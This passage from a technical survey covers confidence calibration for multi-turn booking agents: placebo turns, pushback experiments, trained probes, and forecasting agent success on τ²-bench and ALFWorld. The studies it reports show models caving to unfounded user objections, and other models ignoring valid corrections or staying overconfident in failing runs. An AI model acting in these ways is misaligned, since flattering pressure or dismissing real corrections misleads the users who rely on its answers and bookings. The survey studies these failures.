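Some τ values are low because the model's guess changes from turn to turn. Scoring the true city at every turn, instead of the current guess, raised τ for agreement among Llama 70B's samples from 0.03 to 0.63. The true city gained support among the samples as the hints came in, even while the model's first choice kept changing.

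### What a low InfoECE can hide

InfoECE groups answers by their position in the dialogue, whereas ordinary ECE groups them by confidence. Overconfidence and underconfidence can therefore cancel within an InfoECE group. Suppose that, of the guesses made midway through the games, half have a confidence of 0.9 and are all wrong, while the other half have a confidence of 0.1 and are all right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so this group adds nothing to InfoECE, but its ordinary ECE is 0.9.

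A score could even do perfectly on both measures without using the hints. If accuracy rises from each position to the next, a score that always equals the average accuracy at the current position has an InfoECE of zero and a τ of 1. Computing this score requires knowing the length of the game in advance, but a score based on the turn number alone might come fairly close. The 5.27 therefore shows that P(Sufficient) had about the right average at each stage, but not that it was higher for right guesses than for wrong ones. Testing that would take a measure such as AUROC.

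P(Sufficient) is also designed to estimate whether the hints settle the answer, not the chance that the answer is right. If the hints leave two equally likely cities, a guess is right half the time, but the ideal P(Sufficient) is close to 0 because the hints don't settle the answer. This may suit a booking system better than a true probability would. For the Norwich request, bookpeople = 2 should get a low score even if most customers on that route travel in pairs.

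### Empty turns

Confidence might rise just because the conversation is getting longer. To check this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with a "placebo" turn that adds no useful information, such as "Does the city have people living in it?" with the answer "Yes". If a confidence score depends on information, it should not change after a placebo turn.

On the city game, a placebo raised P(True) for Qwen2.5 72B by 14.61 points, from 51.98 to 66.59. A real hint raised it by 29.27 points, so about half of that rise could have come from the extra turn alone. For Llama 8B, the placebo raised P(True) more than the real hint did, by 11.75 points compared with 9.69. In Twenty Questions, P(True) tended to fall after placebos, so the effect depends on the format.

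P(Sufficient) for Llama 70B fell from 14.27 to 2.97 after a placebo and rose to 27.58 after a real hint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues regard the fall as a strength because the score penalises a useless turn. However, a placebo takes no information away, so the score should have stayed near 14. With Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) fell by 11.80 points after a placebo and 12.98 after a real hint, so it didn't distinguish them. Booking conversations contain many turns that add no information, and a customer's "thanks, that's helpful" shouldn't make the system less sure of the departure station.

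Summarising the history can also shift the confidence score. When a brief summary of the same clues replaced the dialogue in Twenty Questions, Llama 70B's accuracy barely changed, but its average P(Sufficient) fell from 34.80 to 15.30. A developer whose system summarises old turns to save space should therefore set its confidence thresholds using summarised conversations.

### When the user pushes back

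*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user objects without giving a reason. A model answers a factual question in a few words. The simulated user then replies with a random message from a fixed list, such as "Are you certain about that?", a claim that most people would disagree with the answer, an insult, or a different answer. The user objects to both right and wrong answers, and continues until the model changes its answer or the conversation reaches five turns.

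Their measure, ECE@T, is ordinary ECE calculated only on the answers given at turn T. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, in percentage points.

| Score | ECE@1 | ECE@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised token probability | 6.43 | 26.41 |
| The same, with Platt scaling | 12.93 | 26.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 19.77 | 28.10 |
| Stated confidence | 21.96 | 41.72 |
| P(True) | 22.87 | 32.47 |
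| MTCal (a trained probe) | 5.04 | 2.31 |

A single objection quadrupled the error of the token-probability score. The model often switched from a right answer to a wrong one and assigned the new answer a high probability. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose after the objection, the answer had changed from right to wrong. Gemma 2 9B's error rose less, from 10.20 to 15.46.

Most of this damage seems to come from having the objection in the prompt. When Zhang, Li and colleagues scored the second answer against the original question alone, Llama's ECE at turn two was only 8.13. This correction is easy to apply to factual questions because it needs no training.

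Newer models have a similar problem with stated confidence. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that average confidence never moved by more than 0.079 under repeated assertions. GPT-5.6 Luna's confidence rose by 0.033 in a condition where its adjusted rate of giving in was 61.3 points. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), by contrast, found that confidence declined over several rounds of persuasion before a model changed its mind. The results may be compatible, because the decline appeared only in conversations where the model changed its mind, while *Geometric Parrots* averaged over all conversations. Asking for a confidence score also made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

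### A probe trained for later turns

MTCal is a small network that reads the language model's activations and outputs a confidence for the current answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues train it in three steps:

1. They run conversations with objections on 800 training questions, and record each answer's token-probability score and whether it is right.
2. For each turn separately, they group answers with similar scores and calculate the accuracy of each group.
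3. They train the network to output the accuracy of the answer's group, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

With c for the network's output and Acc(t, k) for the accuracy of group k at turn t, the loss is the average of

(Acc(t, k) − c)²

over the turns of each conversation and then over all conversations. An answer in a group that is right 60% of the time thus has a target of 0.6, whether or not that particular answer is right.

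Keeping the turns separate during training is essential. A version trained on groups that pooled all turns had an ECE of 21.29 at turn two, against 2.31 for MTCal. The pooled version's confidence could be too high in one turn and too low in another and still look well calibrated overall.

The targets are the same values that histogram binning would produce if it were fitted to the token-probability scores separately for each turn. The researchers didn't compare MTCal with per-turn histogram binning, which is much simpler, so it is unclear how much the activations contribute. The Brier score over all turns improved less than the ECE, falling from 0.222 to 0.200. MTCal transferred well from TriviaQA to two other sets of factual questions, but all three tasks are similar.

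ConfChat uses the probe while the model is writing. At each step it takes the five most likely next tokens, has the probe score each one, and combines the two numbers:

score = 0.4 · token probability + 0.6 · probe confidence

From the second turn onwards, the method adds the scores from the first turn, so a confident first answer still counts after the user objects. The method raised first-turn accuracy by 1.30% on average and kept accuracy fairly stable under later objections. It worked better than a prompt warning the model about misleading users. However, the system must evaluate five candidates for every token and needs access to the model's activations.

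In one conversation, a user asks for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and the model answers Henry IV. MTCal's confidence in that answer is 0.65. It rises to 0.69 when the model repeats the answer after being told to think again, and to 0.75 when the model repeats it after the user calls the response stupid. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, which is wrong, confidence drops to 0.44. The rise may be justified, since answers the model keeps after an objection are probably right more often than answers it abandons.

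### In a booking, the customer is usually right

The same pattern would be unreasonable for a booking. If the system has recorded Harwich and the customer has rejected it twice, the system's confidence in Harwich should be close to zero.

An objection in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment carries no information, because the simulated user objects whether the answer is right or wrong. A real customer knows where they want to go and objects mostly when the system has it wrong. Suppose that the system is right about 90% of values, and that customers object to 60% of the wrong values but only 2% of the right ones (invented figures). After an objection, the probability that the recorded value is right is

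(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.23

Confidence should therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.23, even if the customer says only "Are you sure?". If customers objected 60% of the time whether the answer was right or wrong, confidence would stay at 0.90, as in the factual questions.

This changes which remedies are useful. Scoring a new value without the latest message works for trivia, but in a booking that message is often the only evidence for the new value. ConfChat adds first-turn scores, which would favour Harwich over the customer's correction. MTCal's training method could still work if the training conversations contained realistic corrections, because the group accuracies would then reflect how often customers are right.

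P(Sufficient) seems to transfer better, since a booking also starts with too little information and gains more over time. However, Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that their games contain no repairs or changes of topic. Requiring confidence to always rise also doesn't work for the state as a whole, because each slot value the customer adds is another the system could get wrong. The requirement makes more sense for a single slot, but even there, the old value's score should fall when the customer changes their mind.

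A booking system can also fail by ignoring what the customer says. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating task-oriented dialogue, counts it as a failure when a system ignores a value the user has supplied or records one without support. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that a GPT model kept 72% to 73% of its wrong answers to answerable questions after the user signalled a problem. The system also has to recognise what kind of change the user wants. In an example from *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025), a user asks to transfer 50 euros to Robert and then says "No 40". The tool call needs a field that marks this as a correction, or the assistant might make two transfers.

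Frequent corrections don't necessarily mean that a booking is failing. On MultiWOZ, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested an alarm that went off whenever a slot had taken at least three successive values. It predicted failed dialogues no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), although it rarely went off.

A value can still influence a model after the user withdraws it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), users repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and then withdrew it, but some of the bias often remained. Adding trusted evidence to the same conversation raised accuracy from 0.368 to 0.929. This is a reason to give the model an up-to-date record of the booking at each turn, so it doesn't have to infer from the history which station still applies.

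### Telling a correction from pressure

Reconsidering an answer can help even when the user gives no reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a model is right with probability a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

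Δ = (1 − a) · c − a · k

The objection raises accuracy if the initial accuracy a is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it gives up. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3 4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at 76%. Its initial accuracy of 66.0% was below that, and it rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly. In the booking example, 23% of the values customers object to are right, far below the 76% break-even point, so reconsidering is worthwhile.

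High confidence only partly protected against giving in. With full-length replies, Qwen3 4B still gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability.

Training a model to resist pressure often makes it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep right answers when users pushed back. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when given real evidence. The models in this study also gave evidence less weight when the user presented it as their own claim. This framing reduced the share of wrong answers that the untrained Llama model corrected from 60.7% to 53.9%. Giving less weight to users' claims is a particular problem in bookings,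 where nearly all evidence about the customer's wishes comes from the customer.

Larger models show the same trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the answer came from a source described as credible, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5's low rates partly reflect corrections it failed to accept.

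Models can be made less responsive to pressure while still using evidence, at least in tests that separate the two clearly. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model quote the parts of a prompt that only apply pressure and the parts that contain relevant information, then reduce its attention to the pressure and increase its attention to the information. When a prompt contained both, the method led Qwen3.5 9B to follow the unsupported claim 5.5% of the time, down from 22.5%, and to use the information 58.2% of the time, up from 44.0%. In a booking, "No, Norwich" is both an objection and the relevant information, so the method would do harm if the model labelled it as pressure.

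Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured directly whether models can tell the two apart. Simulated users pushed seven models towards a right answer in some conversations and a wrong one in others, with the same wording. If H is the share of right users the model gives in to and F the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the model gives in equally often to both. Two GPT-6 models had values between 1.5 and 1.8, and the Ministral and DeepSeek models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to 96% to 100% of users whether they were right or wrong.

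Instructing models to change answers only when given evidence mostly made them less likely to change their answers at all. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the share of wrong users Llama agreed with from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the share of valid corrections Llama accepted from 99% to 38%. A booking system with that instruction might reject most corrections to its mistakes.

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Over 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. Llama was one of the five, even though it gave in to nearly everyone on factual questions. The agents didn't have to judge how convincing the user was, because they could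 rely on the system message. A rail system could likewise accept what the customer says about the destination and number of travellers, but check departure times, fares and identity against its own records.

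## Can confidence predict whether a whole conversation succeeds?

Confidence scores can predict whether a whole conversation succeeds, but only modestly, and no score has worked for all the models and tasks that researchers have tried. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because an agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still give very little information about its overall chance of success.

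### How the benchmarks score an agent

Task-oriented dialogue systems are now usually agents. A language model receives a written policy, such as rules on which tickets it may refund, and descriptions of its tools. At each turn it either writes to the customer or calls a tool.

τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues released in 2025, tests such agents on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks, with a second language model playing the customer. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe the retail tasks as cancelling or changing orders, returning or exchanging goods, changing addresses and giving information. The telecom tasks concern faults with a phone's service, mobile data or picture messages.

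Bouchard and Chauhan explain that a conversation succeeds only if it passes every check for its task. For airline and retail tasks, a program replays the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and checks that the result exactly matches the one the reference actions produce. Six airline tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, and in 40 retail tasks GPT-4.1 also judges whether the agent behaved as required. Telecom tasks instead require the final state of the environment to meet certain conditions, and 20 of them also require particular tool calls.

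This scoring is as strict as joint goal accuracy. If the agent finds the Norwich customer the right train but books two seats instead of one, the conversation scores zero. The checks can also be too lenient, because the program looks for a required fact anywhere in the agent's messages. An agent that states the right fare and later contradicts itself still passes.

The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has 200 tasks and checks whether the agent's calls and final response meet each task's requirements. The single-turn parts test one request at a time.

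### Confidence in a single tool call

Confidence scores for single tool calls work about as well as the better scores for slot values. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 single-turn BFCL requests. Some requests came with one function, others with several to choose from, and some needed more than one call. A program parsed each output and compared its structure with the reference answer.

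Across all requests, the product of the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.76. Semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.72, and P(True) reached 0.68. Sampling took more computation and ranked the calls slightly worse.

The product also beat the average log-probability, which reached 0.71, but differences in difficulty between request types may explain part of this gap. Within each type, the two scores differed by at most 0.02. Output length alone had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58 within the types and 0.61 on the mixture. Requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and are probably harder, so a score that falls with length has an advantage when the types are mixed.

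Ye and colleagues also adapted the scores to the format of tool calls. Because two calls with the same arguments in a different order mean the same thing, they grouped samples by their parsed structure, which improved the sampling methods. Counting only the tokens that carry meaning barely changed the ranking from token probabilities but improved calibration. When they added requests that the available function could not satisfy, where the right response is to make no call, the product's AUROC rose to 0.78.

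### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated whole

A booking usually takes several steps, and the conversation fails if one of them goes wrong and nobody repairs it. Suppose that each step is right 90% of the time and that the agent always states a confidence of 0.9. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated at every step, but, as with the slots of a dialogue state, the share of conversations with no errors depends on how the errors coincide:

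| Number of steps | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

With ten steps, a 10% error rate is enough to spoil every conversation if each error falls in a different one.

For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the exact probability that both are right:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

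p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second steps are right, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. When both probabilities are 0.9, the probability that both steps are right is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The step confidences contain no information about ρ.

For longer conversations there is a product rule that always holds, as long as a wrong step can't be repaired:

R = (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λ_T)

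R is the probability that the whole conversation succeeds, and λₜ is the probability that step t fails given that all earlier steps were right. λₜ differs from the ordinary failure rate of step t because earlier success is evidence about how hard the conversation is. A conversation that has gone well for nine steps is probably an easy one, so its tenth step is more likely to be right than the average tenth step.

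Lin and colleagues also work out the size of this difference. Let pₖ be the ordinary probability that step k is right, qₖ the probability given that all earlier steps were right, and Rₖ₋₁ the probability that all earlier steps were right. Then

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

where ρₖ is the correlation between getting step k right and having made no earlier mistake. With pₖ at 0.9 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the difference is one percentage point when 90% of conversations have been free of errors so far, and about four points when only 35% have. The differences then multiply over the remaining steps, so a small correlation matters much more in a long conversation.

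Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks over up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors by then, but 62% had none. At 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

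In practice a developer would multiply the agent's stated confidences, and the product can err in the opposite direction, overestimating the chance of success. If an agent states 0.95 for steps that are right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, the product over ten steps is 0.60 while the true success rate is 0.35. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions together, ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as the correlation. Correcting the step scores before multiplying them is therefore worthwhile, although it can't remove all the error.

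The assumption that wrong steps are final also fits dialogue badly. A customer who sees "Harwich" in the agent's reply can correct it, and an agent can retry a failed search. To score steps, we therefore have to define a correct step as either one that does what it was meant to do or one that merely leaves success possible. Under the second definition, a search for trains from Harwich counts as correct as long as the customer can still fix the mistake, but nobody can observe this directly during the conversation.

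### Forecasting success during the run

The agent can avoid multiplying step scores by estimating the success of the whole task directly, and it can update this forecast at every step. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). They take the forecast at each checkpoint, pair it with the final outcome of that run (1 for success, 0 for failure), and sort all the pairs into bins by forecast:

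TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |success(m) − forecast(m)|

This is ordinary ECE, applied to checkpoints instead of single outputs. Bin m contains nₘ of the n checkpoints. The share of these that belong to successful runs is success(m), and their average forecast is forecast(m). A run with eight checkpoints contributes eight forecasts but only one outcome.

Pooling forecasts across stages can hide opposite errors early and late in a run, so Lin and colleagues also report the signed gap at each stage, which is the average forecast minus the success rate among runs that reached that stage. They tested agents that searched for answers to HotpotQA questions in up to six steps, and agents in the ALFWorld household environment.

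| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Successful ALFWorld runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, so the runs still going at step 45 are mostly failures. A good forecast would therefore fall as a run continues. Llama's average forecast over the last ten steps must have been at least 0.83, although no more than 17% of those runs succeeded.

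On ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the models' own forecasts did. A simple regression on the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen's runs and 0.768 for Llama's, while the models' forecasts reached only 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's forecasts of success thus tended to be higher at checkpoints in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, the step number was much less informative, with an AUROC of 0.562 for Qwen and 0.495 for Gemini. Qwen's forecasts reached 0.591, and Gemini's also ranked runs better than the step number did.

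Recalibration can hide overconfidence at late turns. On the Qwen HotpotQA runs, one correction fitted to all checkpoints lowered TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late turns almost unchanged. A developer would need to fit the correction separately for early and late turns, or at least check it separately. A few labelled runs may be enough to improve average calibration. With 25 labelled runs, the corrected forecast had a lower TC-ECE than the raw one in about three quarters of resamples. Adding more labelled runs did not improve the ranking.

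A model's confidence in its next action also cannot replace a forecast of whether the whole run will succeed. On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about single actions throughout the run, even as they became overconfident about the outcome. These experiments did not include a customer, whose replies could help a failing run recover or reveal that it is failing.

### Uncertainty from the customer and the tools

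Some of the uncertainty in a conversation comes from outside the agent. Oh and colleagues describe a conversation as a chain of actions A, observations O and environment states E. An action is a message to the customer or a tool call, and an observation is the customer's reply or the tool's result. The environment state contains the conversation so far, which the agent can read, and the database, which it can see only through its tools. The total uncertainty over T turns is

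U(total) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The first term covers the task and the customer's opening request. Each turn then adds uncertainty about the agent's action and the response to it. If U is the negative log-probability, the formula follows from multiplying the probabilities of all these events. For the Norwich customer, the first term covers the missing number of travellers, an action term covers the agent's choice between asking and searching, and an observation term covers the customer's answer.

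Most methods measure only the action terms, because the agent's model supplies those probabilities. The probabilities that the agent's model assigns to the customer's words are a poor substitute for the missing ones. Oh and colleagues found that they differed markedly from those of the model that played the customer. A separate model instructed to predict the next reply or tool result came closer in many cases.

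The sum also measures how predictable the conversation was, which is different from whether it will succeed. An agent may be equally likely to ask for the travel day or the number of travellers first. This adds uncertainty, but either order leads to the right booking. A useful question can even add to the sum because its answer is hard to predict, although the answer leaves the agent better informed. Oh and colleagues suggest subtracting the information gained whenever the agent asks a well-grounded question or looks something up. They sketch how to build this but don't test whether it predicts success better.

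Their pilot study tested simpler scores on τ²-bench, with one run per task. Two of these were the average negative log-probability and the average entropy of the agent's tokens over the conversation. Another was stated confidence, the average of the probabilities the agent gave when prompted at every turn for the chance that its current response was correct. The figures are AUROCs for telling successful conversations from failed ones.

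| Agent and domain | Success rate | Log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The results range from 0.47 to 0.69. The last row is nearly uninformative because a success rate of 96.5% on 114 tasks leaves about four failures. This problem will become common as agents improve, and testing their confidence scores will require many more tasks than τ²-bench has.

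All three scores average over turns, so one disastrous booking call among fifteen harmless messages barely changes them. The stated confidence also referred to the current response rather than the whole task. The pilot is therefore better evidence about averaging scores over turns than about how well a model can judge a finished conversation.

### Three ways to score a finished conversation

Bouchard and Chauhan compared a wider set of scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL and the three τ²-bench domains. They used five models: GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and MiniMax-M3. Each model first attempted every task once, always choosing the most likely next token, and the outcome of this run was the one to predict. It then attempted every task three more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Success rates ranged from 5% for gpt-oss-20b on BFCL to 80% for Qwen3.5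 9B on telecom.

#### Token probabilities

The first family of scores uses the token probabilities of each message or tool call and combines them across turns. The combined score can be the value for the first, last or least certain turn, or the mean over all turns. This choice greatly affected how well the score predicted success. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecom, the product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 with the mean over turns and 0.23 with the first turn alone. No rule was reliable across domains either. For GPT-4o mini, the length-normalised score of the least certain turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail but 0.24 on telecom, so a developer who relied on it for telecom would have sent the wrong conversations for review.

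Three token scores, four ways of combining turns and twenty pairs of model and dataset gave 240 AUROCs. Of these, 91 were below 0.5, fewer than the 120 or so expected if all the scores were uninformative. Only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, but this is still more than the six or so expected by chance, and 15 of the 21 came from telecom.

Conversation length may explain some of these reversals. The more turns a conversation has, the lower the confidence of its least certain turn is likely to be. GPT-4o mini's successful telecom conversations were longer than its failures (16.1 turns against 14.1), so scoring conversations by their least certain turn would tend to give the successful ones lower scores. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule also did badly for MiniMax-M3 on telecom, where successful conversations were slightly shorter.

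#### Self-assessment

For the second family, the model reads the policy, the tool descriptions and the transcript up to the agent's last action, and judges whether the agent completed the task. This takes one extra query per conversation. The prompt describes the transcript as the work of an AI customer-service agent, which should reduce models' tendency to be more confident in their own messages.

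Self-assessment was a good low-compute baseline on BFCL, where P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models. Its AUROC was much lower on airline tasks, ranging from 0.23 to 0.66. Task accuracy didn't explain the variation, since Qwen3.5 9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66. Calibration also varied widely. ECE was 0.05 for GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on telecom and as high as 0.56 elsewhere.

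#### Agreement among re-run conversations

The third family compares the original conversation with the three extra runs. One simple version looks only at which kinds of action the agent used:

agreement = (1/m) · Σⱼ |S ∩ Sⱼ| / |S ∪ Sⱼ|

S is the set of action types in the original run, Sⱼ is the set in re-run j, and m is the number of re-runs. If the original run messaged the customer, searched for trains and made a booking, while a re-run only messaged and searched, the pair scores 2/3. The measure ignores the calls' arguments, so a booking for one person and a booking for two count as full agreement.

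A more thorough version uses another language model to judge whether two conversations reached the same outcome, and takes the share of re-runs that did as the confidence score. Bouchard and Chauhan compared these judgments with the database for 1,365 pairs. The model was right about 88% of the pairs it labelled equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

Agreement was often the strongest signal. The judged version reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5 9B on airline tasks, and the action-type version reached 0.82 for gpt-oss-20b. On airline tasks, the best agreement score was higher than the best self-assessment score for all five models, although only the result for Qwen3.5 9B was clearly distinguishable from chance. Comparing only the first action was nearly useless on τ²-bench because agents usually start by writing to the customer.

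An agent can also fail in the same way every time. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and the judged version fell to 0.34 on them. Across τ²-bench, the judge labeled 95% of pairs of successful runs equivalent, but also 40% of pairs of failed runs. Because failures were common, more than a third of the pairs it labeled equivalent were two failed runs. High agreement is therefore good evidence of success only for an agent that usually succeeds.

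### What the averages hide

Bouchard and Chauhan report average AUROCs of 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement on action types. Each average uses whichever score in the family did best for each model and dataset, which a developer could only know after seeing the results. This selection inflates the three averages by different amounts, because there were twelve token scores to choose from, four agreement scores and two self-assessments. The judged version of agreement has only one score, so its average of 0.69 is not inflated this way.

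It is fairer to keep one rule throughout, as the table does for the fifteen pairs of model and τ²-bench domain. The first and last averages come from Bouchard and Chauhan, and the other two are calculated from their results for each pair.

| Score | Average AUROC | Extra work per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Best single token rule (product for the last turn) | 0.53 | None |
| P(True) | 0.59 | One query |
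| Number of turns, with fewer turns counting as better | 0.66 | None |
| Judged agreement with three re-runs | 0.68 | Three conversations and three short judgements |

Counting turns predicted success better than P(True) and almost as well as running the conversation three more times. Like the step number in the household experiments, it probably works because agents take longer when a task is going badly. But it did worse than chance for GPT-4o mini on telecom, with an AUROC of 0.40, and it can't distinguish right bookings from wrong ones when both are made quickly. Any confidence score for whole conversations should still have to beat it. The comparison doesn't show whether the other scores would add information to the turn count, because Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine them.

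The samples are small throughout. In eight of the twenty model-dataset pairs, fewer than 20 conversations had the rarer outcome, and the 95% intervals typically extended 0.17 to either side. Even in the other twelve, they extended about 0.10, so most differences between the leading scores in any one test could be due to chance. The models tested are also much weaker than the best current ones. More re-runs might help, since the average for judged agreement on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one re-run to 0.68 with three and was still rising.

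### Why a score at the end cannot prevent a wrong booking

All of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores apply to a completed conversation. Suppose the agent books two seats for the Norwich customer in the sixth turn and the conversation ends in the tenth. A low score can then put the conversation at the top of a list for staff to check, and they may still be able to cancel the second seat, but the score comes too late to stop the booking call.

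Mistakes also tend to come early. Lin and colleagues found that in ALFWorld runs with an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The average stated confidence in the mistaken action was about 0.85 for both models. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because they had used up too many of their 50 steps. Booking a non-refundable ticket by mistake is worse, because no later step can undo it.

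To prevent the error, the system needs a confidence score before the booking call is executed. The call's token probabilities are available by then, but they mainly reflect whether the call is consistent with the agent's earlier interpretation of the request. If that interpretation wrongly included two travellers, the agent may generate a booking for two with high probability at every token.

Re-running the conversation first is hard because the real customer won't repeat it three times, and a simulated customer doesn't know how many people are travelling. The re-runs would also need a copy of the booking system to avoid making three more bookings. Bouchard and Chauhan avoided these problems by keeping the transcript fixed and sampling only the agent's next action, five times at each of 647 decision points. With GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, the best score based on these samples had an AUROC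 of 0.59. The agent chose the same action 92% of the time on average, so there was little disagreement to use for prediction. Judged agreement among full re-runs reached an AUROC of only 0.65 for the same model and tasks. With 12 successes in 50 conversations, the difference is too small to show which method is better.

A good early score can prevent a failure only if the system acts on it, for example by asking the customer to confirm the number of seats. Bouchard and Chauhan let every conversation run to its end, so their results don't show how many failures the system would have avoided by pausing before the booking call.

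## How much hallucination can a confidence score catch?

Confidence scores catch many of the hallucinations that a model is unsure about, but few of those it would repeat every time. In task-oriented dialogue, the system can usually also check its output against a source that shows whether it is correct, such as the customer's messages, the search results or the booking record. This check works however confident the model is.

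### What a hallucination contradicts

| The output contradicts | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's words | The state contains bookpeople = 2, but nobody gave a number | Comparison with the conversation, plus confidence |
| The database | The reply offers a 9:15 train that the search did not return | Comparison with the search results |
| The company's policy | The reply promises a refund that the rules exclude | Comparison with the policy text, plus confidence |
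| The record of actions | The reply confirms a booking, but no booking call succeeded | Comparison with the log of tool calls |

A confidence score is rarely needed to catch hallucinations that a program can detect by checking the reply against search results or logs. For example, the program can check that the departure time in a reply matches a train the search returned. It can also block the sentence "Your tickets are booked" until a booking call has succeeded.

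Checking a value against the customer's words is harder because people express values in many ways. A text search finds no number in the Norwich request, so it catches the invented 2. But it also finds no number in "my wife and I are travelling", where 2 is right. Confidence helps with such cases, and with wording that has two possible meanings. Policy questions need it too, because a rule about "serious illness" may be easy to find but hard to apply to a particular customer.

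Each comparison also checks only one step. If the state wrongly contains Harwich, the reply can list real trains from Harwich and still match the database.

Closed-domain hallucinations are errors that contradict a source the model has been given. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) see no clear statistical reason why these must occur, because a system that can check an output against the source can filter out the mistakes.

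### Hallucination in each part of the system

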